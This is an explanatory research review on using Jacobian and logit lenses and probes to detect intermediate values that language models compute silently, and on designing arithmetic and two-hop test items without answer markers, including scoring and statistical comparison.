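One independent replication of the Jacobian lens failed on GPT-2 small and medium, 2019 models with 124 million and 355 million weights. The logit lens ranked the model's next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This doesn't contradict the original paper, which also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token.

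The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on. This is a more serious objection, since the lens's matrix includes effects on later positions. The result counts against using the lens to forecast GPT-2's text, but the replication didn't test whether the lens can find intermediate values in a calculation that the model doesn't write out.

The same experiment showed that next-token scores can be misleading. With only the largest 1% of its weights kept, the lens appeared to win at seven of the 11 layers in the small model, but mostly by listing commas, spaces and other common filler.

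*The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, repeats the original comparison more closely. It applies the original six prompt sets to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, with a lens built from 100 Wikipedia texts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication on the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B, with new prompts and a different measure based on the concept's rank. The table compares their results. A score of 1 means the lens always ranked the concept first.

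| Prompt set | 0.8B model, Jacobian lens | 0.8B model, logit lens | 27B model, reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.781 | 0.432 | replicated |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 | arithmetic failed to replicate |
| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 | ambiguous |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 | replicated |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 | low scores, but considered a success |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 | failed to replicate |

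The 0.8B results support the claim that intermediate concepts are easier to read with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens. The tutorial didn't test the tuned lens. The Jacobian and logit lenses both scored close to zero on association and poetry, the two sets on which the tuned lens failed in the original study. Perhaps the small model rarely forms those concepts, or perhaps they are hard to read.

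The arithmetic row matters most for the running example, and the two replications disagree on it. The review suggests that experimenter error or a weaker model may explain the failure at 27B. A weaker model seems less likely, because the other replication succeeded on a model more than 30 times smaller, though the prompts were different and the 27B set may have been harder. It would help to know how often the lenses rank an unrelated number as highly as the intermediate value. If 8 appears near the top about as often as 9 for "(7 + 2) * 4 =", the lens has only detected that the prompt is about numbers.

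Two further tests provide less evidence. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) runs the six tasks on Qwen3-8B, but it compares versions of the Jacobian lens and uses different measures. The review also mentions a trial on Qwen3.5-397B, with a lens that took about an hour to build from four prompts on eight processors. The results looked reasonable, but the reviewer had not checked them closely. That trial mostly shows that the method is practical on a large open model.

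### Choosing a readout position

A good readout position is a token where the model could already have formed the value, and where neither that value nor the answer is a likely next token. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applies a similar precaution to addition problems. Dalton trained probes on Olmo-3-7B at three positions: the end of the prompt, two-thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, and the token for an answer digit. At the answer digit, Dalton probed for carries but not for output digits, because the answer would often already be available there.

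The carry probes were about equally accurate at all three positions. This result can't be used to tell when the model worked out a carry, because the operands determine the carry and were available at every position. Comparing positions is useful only if the researcher can say what a probe should find at each one.

If each symbol in "(7 + 2) * 4 =" is one token, the rule gives these choices for a probe that looks for 9.

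| Readout position | Could the model have formed 9? | Likely next token | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes, if it adds before the bracket closes | ")" | Early check |
| ) | Yes | An operator or "=" | Main position |
| * | Yes | A number | Avoid, since the state may encode a guess at the next operand |
| 4 | Yes, and possibly 36 | "=" or another operator | Second position |
| = | Yes, and probably 36 | 36 | Comparison only |

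A positive result is most convincing at the closing bracket. By then the model has read both operands of the sum but not the multiplier, and the next token is probably a symbol. If a probe finds 9 there, the upcoming answer cannot explain it, although the probe may still be adding 7 and 2 itself.

A negative result at the bracket is much weaker evidence. The experiments on Llama and Qwen suggest that models can leave the whole calculation until the last token, so the model may not have computed 9 by then. The "4" is also worth probing, because the model has all the numbers by that point but is still predicting a symbol next. If the probe finds 9 there, the researcher should vary the multiplier to check that the probe is not recovering 9 from a 36 that the model has already computed.

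At the equals sign, the useful evidence is in the layers before the answer, 36, becomes readable. The researcher should choose those layers on one set of expressions and test the probe on another, because searching every layer and position for the intermediate result, 9, will eventually find one by chance. If 9 appears only at the equals sign, probing a different position can't separate the calculation from the upcoming answer, so the prompt has to change.

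## Writing prompts without answer markers

The easiest way to avoid the equals sign is to read the model's state before it. The state at the "4" in "(7 + 2) * 4 =" is the same whether or not an equals sign follows, because later tokens can't affect it. A researcher can look for 9 at the closing bracket or at the "4", then let the same run continue past the equals sign to check that the model writes 36. For this purpose, a prompt is marker-free if no answer marker appears at or before the token where the researcher reads the state.

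But the model may not have calculated anything by then, since the expression could still continue. Other ways of writing the item make it useful for the model to calculate the value earlier, or separate the calculation from the answer.

No published test set appears to omit the equals sign for the stated purpose of preventing this shortcut. Researchers created the two most useful designs to test whether a model can calculate silently, so the results don't show how much an equals sign would have helped.

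### Six ways to rewrite the item

The procedure is much the same for every form:

1. Choose numbers whose intermediate value appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If a lens will read the state, the value should also be a single token, as every numeric target was in Dalton's study.
2. Where the form allows it, tell the model before the expression that it will need the value. This announces a task without marking the token after which the answer comes.
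3. Take the marker out of the item, the worked examples, the instructions and the start of the model's reply.
4. Choose a readout position where the next token is easy to predict and has nothing to do with the arithmetic.
5. Decide how to score the item, since a script can no longer look for the text after "=".
6. Print the tokens of the old and new versions and compare them.

| Form | "(7 + 2) * 4 =" becomes | Cue removed | Cue left | Where to read | How to score |
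|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop early | (7 + 2) * 4 | "=" | None, but also no reason to calculate yet | ")", then "4" | Continue with "=" and check for 36 |
| Words | Add seven and two, then multiply by four. | "=" and the familiar string of symbols | The request itself, and the end of the message | The comma | Accept "36" or "thirty-six" |
| Continuing sentence | The tickets cost (7 + 2) * 4 dollars. Ana has 35 dollars, so she | "=" and the number as output | "so", which announces a conclusion | The first "dollars" | Compare the probabilities of "can" and "cannot" |
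| Neutral token | Keep the value of (7 + 2) * 4 in mind. I will ask for it later. | "=" and an immediate answer | "the value of" | The first period | Ask for the value in a later message |
| Filler tokens | What is (7 + 2) * 4? . . . . . . . . . . | "=" and the short distance to the answer | The question, and perhaps the last dot | The middle dots | Ask for a number only and match it exactly |
| Copying | Copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" and concentrate on (7 + 2) * 4 while you write. | "=" and any request to state the value | "concentrate on" | "ook" in the copied "crookedly" | Check the copy, then ask for the value |

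### Words, sentences and periods

Writing the item in words removes any shortcut that depends on the exact string of symbols, but the order of the words matters. In "Add seven and two, then multiply by four", the comma corresponds to the closing bracket. At that point the model has read both parts of the sum but not the multiplier, and the next token is probably "then". "Four times the sum of seven and two" is a worse choice because the model has already read the multiplier when it reaches the sum, so 9 and 36 could appear at the same token.

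A question in words still signals that an answer is due, and the model may compute the result at whatever token comes last. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, examined the last token of simple word problems in Llama 3 8B. The operation that the story implied, such as addition for "buys", appeared there around layers 13 and 14. The numbers arrived in layers 15 and 16, and the model calculated the result from about layer 18. Other researchers found a similar sequence at the equals sign, so replacing "=" with a question mark and reading the activations there would help very little.

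In a word problem, the model also has to work out which calculation the story calls for. To separate this step from the arithmetic, Cheng and colleagues wrote the same problem in several ways. One version said that Weng earns $12 an hour and worked for 50 minutes, then asked how much she earned. A second told the same story but asked only for the expression, not its value. A third gave the model the expression and asked for its value, either with "What is the value of ...?" or by adding "= ?" after the expression.

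Without written reasoning, the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models made fewer mistakes writing the expression than calculating its value. A low score on questions written in words may therefore come from weak arithmetic, and asking for the expression separately is an easy way to check. The study counts the two wordings of the arithmetic question as one setting, so it has no separate estimate of the equals sign's effect.

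Putting the expression inside a sentence helps only if the sentence doesn't stop where the answer would go. "The value of (7 + 2) * 4 is" has no equals sign, but its final "is" signals just as clearly that a number comes next. Such prompts are common in work on internal states. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completes with 8. An example in the paper's companion code, *jacobian-lens*, also ends in "is", but the code applies the lens one token earlier, at the end of "the country shaped like a boot". Applying the lens before the "is" also works for arithmetic.

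A better sentence continues with something that depends on the value without stating it. For example, if the tickets cost (7 + 2) * 4 dollars and Ana has 35, she cannot afford them. Ana's amount has to be close to 36, because if she had 20 or 60 dollars, a model that has only narrowed the cost to the thirties could still get the right answer. Some properties of the answer don't test the sum at all. A model can determine that (7 + 2) * 4 is even without computing 7 + 2, because any whole number times 4 is even.

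The output can also be a letter. In one experiment in the workspace paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage and had to give the first letter of the number of characters in a line. For a line of 46 characters, it answered "F", for "forty-six". The model never wrote a number, but number tokens appeared in the Jacobian lens at more positions than when it had to give the count itself. In the running example, the model would have to give "t", the first letter of the answer in words. This would make 36 an unwritten intermediate value too, so a readout of 36 would no longer match the next token. The letter itself is a poor test, since every number from 20 to 39 begins with "t".

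Periods and newlines are promising readout positions, though the evidence is limited. In one example from the workspace paper, Claude had to decide whether to repeat its last choice, A, or switch to B. At the prompt's final period, the lens showed words for repeating or switching, depending on which the situation required, even though Claude's whole reply was a single letter.

The researchers also built an experimental lens that describes a state in short phrases. For most tokens, the phrases were likely continuations of the text, but at periods, newlines and the ends of messages, they were often comments on the situation. The paper suggests that the states at these tokens may really differ, but this is a tentative reading of examples from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

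A period at the end of a chat message comes just before the reply, so another sentence should follow it. The period also shouldn't come directly after a number, because the model may treat the "4." in "(7 + 2) * 4." as the start of a decimal such as 4.5.

### Filler tokens between question and answer

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. They mainly studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and told them to answer immediately, without written reasoning. These tokens give the model extra positions to calculate in, and give the researcher positions to read that belong to neither the question nor the answer.

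One of the team's four tasks was a system of equations. Each prompt assigned values between 0 and 99 to some variables with nonsense names. It defined others by multiplying an earlier variable by 2 or 3 and then adding or subtracting a constant. The model then had to do a similar calculation on one variable. Some variables were distractors, so the model had to follow the names rather than just use the most recent numbers.

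In one item, the variable bec is 50, and the question is about cad, which depends on bec. The steps are 2 × 50 = 100, 100 − 21 = 79 (the value of cad), 2 × 79 = 158, and 158 − 29 = 129. The prompt contains only the 50 and the constants.

Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36% on a slightly easier version. On a simpler addition task, counting ("1 2 3 4 5") and the alphabet helped about as much as dots, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the gain.

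The team applied the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of DeepSeek V3's layers to find the intermediate values. From each token's probability they subtracted its average over all prompts, which removed tokens that rank high regardless of the question. They then summed these scores across positions and layers to rank the tokens for each prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts in which each value ranked near the top of the number tokens. It covers 1,824 prompts in six conditions: 10, 25 or 50 dots, and counting with 5, 10 or 25 numbers.

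| Value | In the example | First | Top two | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number, given in the prompt | 50 | 0 | 2 | 22 | 51 |
| Starting number times its multiplier | 100 | 3 | 11 | 42 | 64 |
| Variable in the question | 79 | 55 | 82 | 95 | 97 |
| That variable times its multiplier | 158 | 30 | 61 | 86 | 93 |
| Answer | 129 | 6 | 22 | 65 | 80 |

The variable in the question came first in the list in 55% of prompts, and the answer in only 6%. At an equals sign, by contrast, the answer has to dominate the last layers. The starting number hardly ever came near the top, so the list doesn't simply repeat the prompt either. To check for chance matches, the team looked for each variable's value in the list from a different prompt and found it in the top five only 1.3% of the time.

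The upcoming answer was still in the top five in 65% of prompts. Dots weaken the link between a readout and the next output but don't remove it, and a trained probe could pick up the answer at a dot as it could at an equals sign. An untrained lens is safer because it can't learn that 129 tends to go with 79.

These percentages pool all the filler positions, so they don't show where each value appeared. To find out, the team compared 500 prompts in each of three conditions. With no filler, the whole chain formed at the position where the model had to answer, with the earlier steps in earlier layers. With 25 dots, the same values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a visual comparison on a single task, and it can't establish that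 the model uses a different algorithm in each case.

A second task, in which the model added two numbers from memory, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, gives more exact locations. With ten dots as filler, the first number was easiest to read at the label "Filler:", just before the dots, where it was the top number in 79% of correctly answered questions. The second was easiest to read at one of the dots (58%), and the sum just before the model wrote it (89%). So away from the marker, filler may be much more useful for finding an intermediate value than for finding the final result.

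On questions that DeepSeek V3 got wrong, both atomic numbers were still readable but the sum was almost absent. The model had apparently recalled the numbers but failed to add them, which researchers would miss if they discarded wrong answers.

The team also tested whether the dots contributed to the answer. They used 409 pairs of equation problems that had the same final calculation but different values for the variable in the question. In each pair, they replaced the information that later tokens could draw from one problem's 100 dots with the information from the other's. The other problem's answer rose from about 236th place to 15th in the model's predictions. The model changed its answer in 35% of cases but gave the other problem's answer in only 6%, so the replacement mostly disrupted the calculation. The results still show that the dots carried information specific to each problem.

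The study's prompts still end with an answer marker, "Answer:", after the filler dots. Its position there would not affect a reading taken at the dots, but each prompt begins with five worked examples in the same format, so "Answer:" also appears before the dots. The definitions contain equals signs too, though these assign values and don't signal that a result should follow. A stricter version would use "Let bec be 50" for definitions, omit "Answer:" everywhere and put the request for the number in the instructions.

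### Calculating while copying a sentence

The copying task in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* separates the calculation from the output more completely. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on something else, which in the arithmetic version was evaluating 3² − 2. They applied the Jacobian lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly".

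The token "ook" is a good place to take a readout because, once the model has begun the word, the next token is almost certain to be "edly", so a number in the readout can't be a prediction of what comes next. At "ook", the lens first showed "arithmetic" and "math". In later layers it showed "nine", the intermediate value, then "seven", the result. In the last layers it switched to "edly". Neither 9 nor 7 appears in the prompt or in the copied sentence.

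The words "answer" and "equals" appeared in the readout alongside the result, even though the prompt contained no equals sign. This is a single example, but it shows that the model can represent the idea of an answer without being given a marker. Removing the marker from the text therefore doesn't guarantee that the idea is absent from the model's state.

The researchers ran many trials with different expressions and counted a success when the target was the lens's top token at any layer and any position. The success rate was about zero when the prompt had no instruction about the expression. When the prompt told the model to focus on the expression, the target appeared in a substantial share of trials, usually more often in larger models.

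The model mostly did not need an instruction to calculate, as a further condition in the paper's appendix shows. In that condition, the prompt mentioned the target without an instruction. On the arithmetic task, the mention alone put the target in the readout on most trials, and an explicit instruction to focus on it raised the rate only a little. Telling the model not to think about the target produced almost the same rate as mentioning it. Only a milder instruction, that the target was irrelevant to the task, brought the rate well below that of a mention, though it stayed above zero.

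What the mention-only condition means for a test depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that a model calculates on command, the evidence is the difference between the instruction and the mention, which is small. If the claim is only that the model works out 36 with no answer marker, the mention is a success too, and perhaps a better test, since it contains even fewer cues. The right comparison for that claim is a prompt with no expression, or with a different one. A test for "(7 + 2) * 4" should include all of these:

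- **Instruction:** Copy the sentence and concentrate on (7 + 2) * 4 while you write.
- **Mention only:** The expression (7 + 2) * 4 appears in this message. Copy the sentence.
- **Different expression:** Copy the sentence and concentrate on (6 + 2) * 4 while you write.
- **No expression:** Copy the sentence.

The different expression checks that the readout moves from 9 and 36 to 8 and 32.

The design has other limits. The model may have calculated a result found at "ook" when it first read the expression, not while copying, since attention can carry the result forward to any later token. Counting a success at any layer and position also gives the target many chances to appear, so every condition must have the same number of positions. The trials measured how often the target appeared, so the evidence for an intermediate value during copying comes mainly from the 3² − 2 example. The published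 results are for Claude models, and a smaller open model may not be able to do both tasks at once.

The wording of a prompt can change the results a great deal. In a related task, the model had to keep count of the characters in a line, and the researchers measured what share of the number tokens at the top of the readout were correct. For Claude Opus 4.5, this share ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how they phrased the instruction. They used five to eight phrasings per condition, which is a sensible minimum for comparing conditions.

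### Scoring without a marker

The simplest replacement for a marker is an instruction at the start of the prompt. Brauer and colleagues, for example, told the model to reply with the number and nothing else. The script then only has to compare the reply with 36. The instruction is still a cue, but it comes long before the readout position and doesn't identify a particular token as the last one before the answer.

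If the model replies in free text, the script should accept "36", "thirty-six" and "It comes to 36." Taking the last number in the reply usually works. The script should set aside any reply that includes "7 + 2 is 9", because the model was supposed to find that intermediate value without writing it out. Cheng and colleagues used another language model to grade answers that a script can't match, such as algebraic expressions. Its grades matched human judgements on 94% of 120 samples.

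A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can avoid parsing by comparing the probabilities of a few possible continuations. For the running example, the researcher could compare 36 with 15, the result of ignoring the brackets, and with 32 and 40, which are also multiples of 4. If the model writes one digit at a time, the score for 36 is the probability of "3" multiplied by the probability of "6" after "3".

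Prompts with only two possible answers need more care, because a model that always answers "cannot" gets half the items right if the set is balanced. It helps to give each item twice, once with 35 dollars and once with 37, and to count it as correct only if the model answers both versions correctly. A model that always gives the same answer then scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

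In the copying and neutral-token forms, the model doesn't give the answer during the reading. The researcher can ask for it in a later message and use the reply to sort the items, but a correct reply doesn't prove that the model had calculated the value earlier, because it may have done so only when asked. In the copying task, the script should check that the copy is exact, or "ook" may not be where the researcher expects it.

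### Details that spoil a rewrite

**Spaces.** Deleting the equals sign from "(7 + 2) * 4 =" can leave a space at the end, as a separate token that rarely comes last in ordinary text. Filler items can also differ in token count. In the dots study, a dot with its space was one token but a number in the counting filler was two, so ten numbers gave the model twice as many tokens as ten dots.

**Worked examples.** If the examples before an item end in "Answer: 24", the prompt contains an answer marker even if the item itself doesn't. Even without that marker, if five examples in a row have ten dots and then a number, the tenth dot becomes a reliable sign that the answer comes next. Liu's tests with invented delimiters suggest that models readily treat new strings as answer markers. Varying the number of dots between examples makes the last dot harder to recognize, and taking the reading in the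 middle of the row keeps it some distance from that dot.

Wrapping the expression in a story or adding filler gives the model more tokens to work with. DeepSeek V3's accuracy nearly doubled with filler, so a researcher who compared "(7 + 2) * 4 =" with a version that had 50 dots couldn't separate the effect of the marker from the effect of the extra tokens. A fairer comparison puts the same 50 dots before the question in one version and after it in the other.

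**The intermediate value in the prompt.** The intermediate value, 9, can appear in the prompt in ways that are easy to overlook. Filler that counts to ten includes a 9. It may also be a question's number in a list, the number of dots given in the instructions, or a digit in 49 if the model reads digits one at a time. Even in a well-designed system of equations, a distractor will sometimes happen to have the same value as the variable in the question. A script can search the full text for the intermediate value, as a numeral and as a word, and drop every item that contains it.

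## Checking what removing the marker changed

A model can score lower without the equals sign for at least two reasons. The sign may have let the model use a shortcut, so the original score overstated what it can do. Or the model may still be able to do the calculation but no longer recognize that calculation is the task, so the new score understates what it can do.

### Comparing the scores item by item

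The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher writes 200 items of the form (a + b) * c and gives each one to a model twice, once with an equals sign and once without. The model gets 184 right with the sign and 150 without it.

| | Right without "=" | Wrong without "=" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with "=" | 144 | 40 | 184 |
| Wrong with "=" | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

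Removing the sign cost the model 40 items and gained it 6. The drop in accuracy is the difference between these, divided by the number of items:

drop = (40 − 6) / 200 = 0.17, or 17 points

With b items lost, c gained and n in total, the standard error of the drop is:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(46 − 5.8) / 200 ≈ 0.032

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Here that is about 6 points, so the interval runs from about 11 to 23 points.

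McNemar's test uses only the 46 items whose result changed. If the sign made no difference to accuracy, losses and gains should be about equally common, as with the heads and tails of a fair coin. The test statistic measures how far they are from that:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 34² / 46 ≈ 25

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 25 less than once in a million. If only a few items change, the researcher should use the exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly.

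The item-by-item counts are worth reporting because different patterns of change can produce the same totals. Scores of 184 and 150 would also result from 34 losses and no gains, or from 50 losses and 16 gains. In the second case, the two versions would produce quite different behaviour, with changes in both directions.

The interval estimates how the drop might vary if the researcher wrote another 200 items with different numbers and removed the sign in the same way. It doesn't account for the choice of wording. Another marker-free wording could produce a drop of 2 points or 40, so the researcher should repeat the comparison with several such wordings.

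None of these figures identifies the cause of the drop, because they depend only on which answers were right. The drop, the interval and McNemar's statistic would be the same whether the model continued the expression in all 40 lost items, for instance with "+ 3", or ignored the brackets in all 40, which would give 15 for "(7 + 2) * 4".

Reading the 40 lost replies is therefore the cheapest next step. It also helps to split accuracy into two parts:

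accuracy = share of replies that give a number × share of those numbers that are right

Suppose 166 of the 200 marker-free replies gave a number and 150 of those were right. That is 90%, close to the 92% the model scored with the equals sign, so most of the drop would come from replies in which it didn't attempt an answer. But the model may have skipped the harder items, so the researcher should also check how it did on the same 166 items with the sign. If all 200 replies gave a number, a failure to attempt the calculation couldn't explain the drop.

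### How far format alone can move a score

A change in format can easily cause a 17-point drop. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They supplied the first two tokens of each reply and let the model write the rest. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy from 42% to 78% and Qwen3-14B's from 72% to 87%. The two tokens were a period with two newlines and then "Okay" for Olmo, and "Alright" and then a comma for Qwen. Each model got the same opening for every problem, so the opening gave no information about the answer.

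To interpret this result, the team separated what a model can do from what it is likely to do:

P(opening and continuation) = P(opening) × P(continuation, given the opening)

Olmo could already write good solutions when its reply began with "Okay", but it rarely began that way. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and the trained model scored 75%. A low score on a marker-free prompt could similarly mean that the model rarely starts the right kind of reply.

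When the opening began with "Answer", however, Olmo gave a short answer without working through the problem. An answer marker can therefore lower the score on a test that allows written reasoning. The position of a cue also matters. Olmo scored about 70% when the team inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of a reply, but 23% to 30% when they inserted it at the start of a later paragraph. With no cue, it scored 38% in this experiment.

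The effect of "Okay" came at least partly from the training data. The word opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples used in a late stage of Olmo's training. The team replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and retrained the model. With "Chicken" in the opening, the retrained model scored 37.2%, while a model trained on the unedited sample scored 2.4%. A test writer therefore can't tell from a token's ordinary meaning whether a model will treat it as a cue. The effect also varies between models, and the team found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B.

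Changing even one noun in a prompt can greatly affect how often a model fails. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Each prompt used one of eight objects, including a drink, a book and the keys. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Over five random samples of prompts, the failure rate with "the keys" ranged from 75% to 93%.

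The cause is unclear. The researchers found a feature of the model's internal state that was active almost only when the prompt mentioned keys, but removing it did not improve accuracy. The paper also doesn't break down the wrong answers. The model may have written "the", because "the keys to" often continues with something like "the house". That would count as a failure even if the model could tell who received the keys. Comparing the probabilities of "John" and "Mary" would test whether it could. The result shows how large such effects can be, but one small model from 2019 and one task aren't enough to establish their usual size. Sclar and colleagues had already measured in 2023 how much accuracy on classification tests depends on the choice of prompt.

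*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an answer marker directly. The researchers gave Llama-3.1 8B trivia questions and began its replies with "Given the question, my answer is: ". On three sets of questions, accuracy changed by less than one point. The standard prompt already included an instruction to answer directly and five solved examples, so the task was probably clear without the extra phrase. This suggests that a marker has little effect when the request is already clear, at least for factual recall.

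The study's main experiment began each reply with the first token of the correct answer. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers that were at least two tokens long. The team reports the results item by item, as in the invented example. Without the added token, Llama-3.1 8B got 4,628 of 12,253 questions wrong. Adding it corrected 46.3% of those errors and spoiled 5.5% of the answers that had been right, or about five corrections for every answer spoiled.

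Unlike a change of format, this cue gives away part of the answer, so the control experiments are more useful here. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average, and in the two Llama models tested, a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. An unfamiliar token in the wrong place can thus lower accuracy by itself. If accuracy drops when a researcher replaces the equals sign with another symbol, the new symbol may be part of the cause.

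### Tests that separate the two explanations

The most informative test items are conflict items, where the suspected shortcut and the task give different answers. For example, the correct answer to "4 * (7 + 2)" is 36, but ignoring the brackets and working from left to right gives 30. The researcher should run such items with and without the equals sign and count how often the model gives the shortcut's answer. This count is more useful than accuracy alone, because a model may make errors if it finds this order harder, but it is unlikely to give the shortcut's exact answer repeatedly by accident. To test for copying, the researcher can plant a wrong answer in the prompt and count how often the model repeats it.

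Testing whether a model has memorized an expression requires a different kind of conflict. The prompt could say that "+" means "minus", so that "(7 + 2) * 4" comes to 20, while a memorized continuation would still be 36. An answer of 36 could also mean that the model overlooked the new rule, so the researcher should first check that the model can apply it to simpler expressions such as "7 + 2".

Sok and colleagues used a similar idea to test whether a correct first token does more than narrow down the answer. If someone asks which city hosted an Olympics and adds that its name starts with "P", a person could guess Paris without knowing. The team therefore paired questions of the same type and tried each one with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's. Llama-3.1 8B changed its original answer in 74% of cases with the right token and 78% with the wrong one, so a changed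 answer showed little about what the model knew. But comparing the two cues also showed that the model continued the right token more confidently than the wrong one in about two-thirds of cases, when chance would give half.

If the model didn't understand the marker-free prompt, a few solved examples in the new format should help. The researcher should add the same number of examples to the version with the equals sign, since they may improve that score too. In the invented case, a rise from 150 to about 184 would suggest that the model mainly needed to learn what to do. But the examples could also teach it a new marker or shortcut, so the conflict items are worth rerunning with the examples included.

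Replacing the equals sign with a symbol such as "|" removes the familiar marker but still ends the prompt with an extra token. If the model does as well with "|" as with "=", the equals sign itself is not essential, and an extra token or a sign that the expression has ended may be enough. If the model does worse, it may have lost a shortcut tied to "=" or may not know what "|" means. Worked examples that use "|" help distinguish these explanations. Researchers should try several symbols, since any one may have acquired a meaning in training.

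The researcher can also test partial inputs, which keep the marker but remove part of the task, as in "* 4 =". The model then can't do the intended computation, so a high score means it is getting the answer some other way.

The baseline is the accuracy of the best blind guess. When a and b range from 1 to 9, there are 81 equally likely pairs, and 9 of them add up to 10. Someone who saw only "* 4 =" could always answer 40 and be right 11% of the time. Knowing the first number doesn't help, because "(7 + ?) * 4 =" has nine equally likely answers, so a guess is still right 11% of the time.

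Removing the operators instead can expose a flaw in the set of items. If every item has the form (a + b) * c, the numbers in "7 2 4 =" determine the answer, and a model that has seen a few worked examples doesn't need to read the operators. Mixing operations fixes this, so that the same three numbers also appear in "(7 - 2) * 4", which is 20, and "7 + 2 * 4", which is 15.

Language researchers have long tested systems on partial inputs. Natural language inference, for example, is the task of deciding whether one sentence supports another. In 2018, researchers reported that classifiers could do much better than chance at this task when they saw only the second sentence, the hypothesis.

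If a model does no better than guessing on the partial input, that rules out only shortcuts that work without the missing part. A model that combines all the numbers in the wrong way would fail on the partial input but could still get the full item right. Success on the partial input shows only that a shortcut is available, since the model may still do the calculation when it sees the full item.

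The table shows how to read the results for the invented case.

| Test | Suggests a lost shortcut | Suggests an unclear request |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict items | The shortcut's answer is common with "=" and rarer without it | The shortcut's answer is rare in both versions |
| Worked examples without a marker | The score stays near 150 | The score rises to about 184 |
| Neutral symbol, with worked examples | The score stays near 150 | The score rises to about 184 |
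| Partial input with "=" | The score is well above the best blind guess | The score is no better than the best blind guess, which only weakens the case for a shortcut |

The results may well be mixed, because both explanations can be true of the same model. If worked examples raise the marker-free score from 150 to 170, the model probably missed those 20 items because the request was unclear, and the researcher still has to explain the other 14.

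### Misleading successes and failures on two-hop questions

A two-hop question requires a model to combine two facts. To answer "Who created Kevin's favorite programming language?", it has to recall that Kevin's favorite language is Python, and then who created Python. If the model answers immediately, Python is an unwritten intermediate value, like 9 in the arithmetic item. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used such questions to investigate whether models can reason without writing out the steps, and found that a model's success or failure on them can be misleading.

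A model may get a real-world question right because the answer to the whole question appeared in its training text, or because it needs only part of the question. When the team tested 19 models on real-world facts, it removed questions that a model could answer without the starting name or without the first relationship. It also scored each model only on questions where the model could recall both facts separately. These filters remove some misleading successes, but not answers memorized from the training text.

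The team invented the facts to rule out memorization. It trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a made-up city), then asked them where Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

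An unclear request probably didn't cause this failure. The training data included two-hop questions with immediate answers for 450 other sets of facts, and each test prompt contained 20 solved examples. For the open models, the team also restricted replies to valid answers, so the models couldn't fail by writing something irrelevant.

The team then tried to make the two steps easier. A model processes its layers in order, so it can use the first fact to look up the second only if it stores the first in an earlier layer. If models stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs should be in the right order by chance, so layer order alone could not explain a complete failure. Training the first facts into early layers and the second into later ones did not solve the problem. Neither did training the model to represent the intermediate name, such as Hay, partway through.

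Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document, or in the same prompt alongside ten unrelated sets of facts, so this evidence doesn't show that models can't combine facts silently. The success with shared documents is harder to interpret. Balesni and colleagues point out that training on both facts together makes the first name predictive of the final answer, so the model could have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing.

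The strongest evidence comes from questions that combine an invented fact with one the model already knew. For example, the team taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, liked the programming language Scala, then asked about Scala's creator or release year without naming the language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out any steps. It knew the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. If it had always combined the facts it knew, it would have scored about 64%, roughly three times as high.

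Balesni and colleagues say that no shortcut could produce this result. That is convincing for facts such as a favorite programming language, which a name doesn't reveal. It is less certain for their example of Nadia Virtanen, whose country of birth is Finland, because Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. Asking the model the same questions about her before teaching it any invented facts would show how much it can guess from her name.

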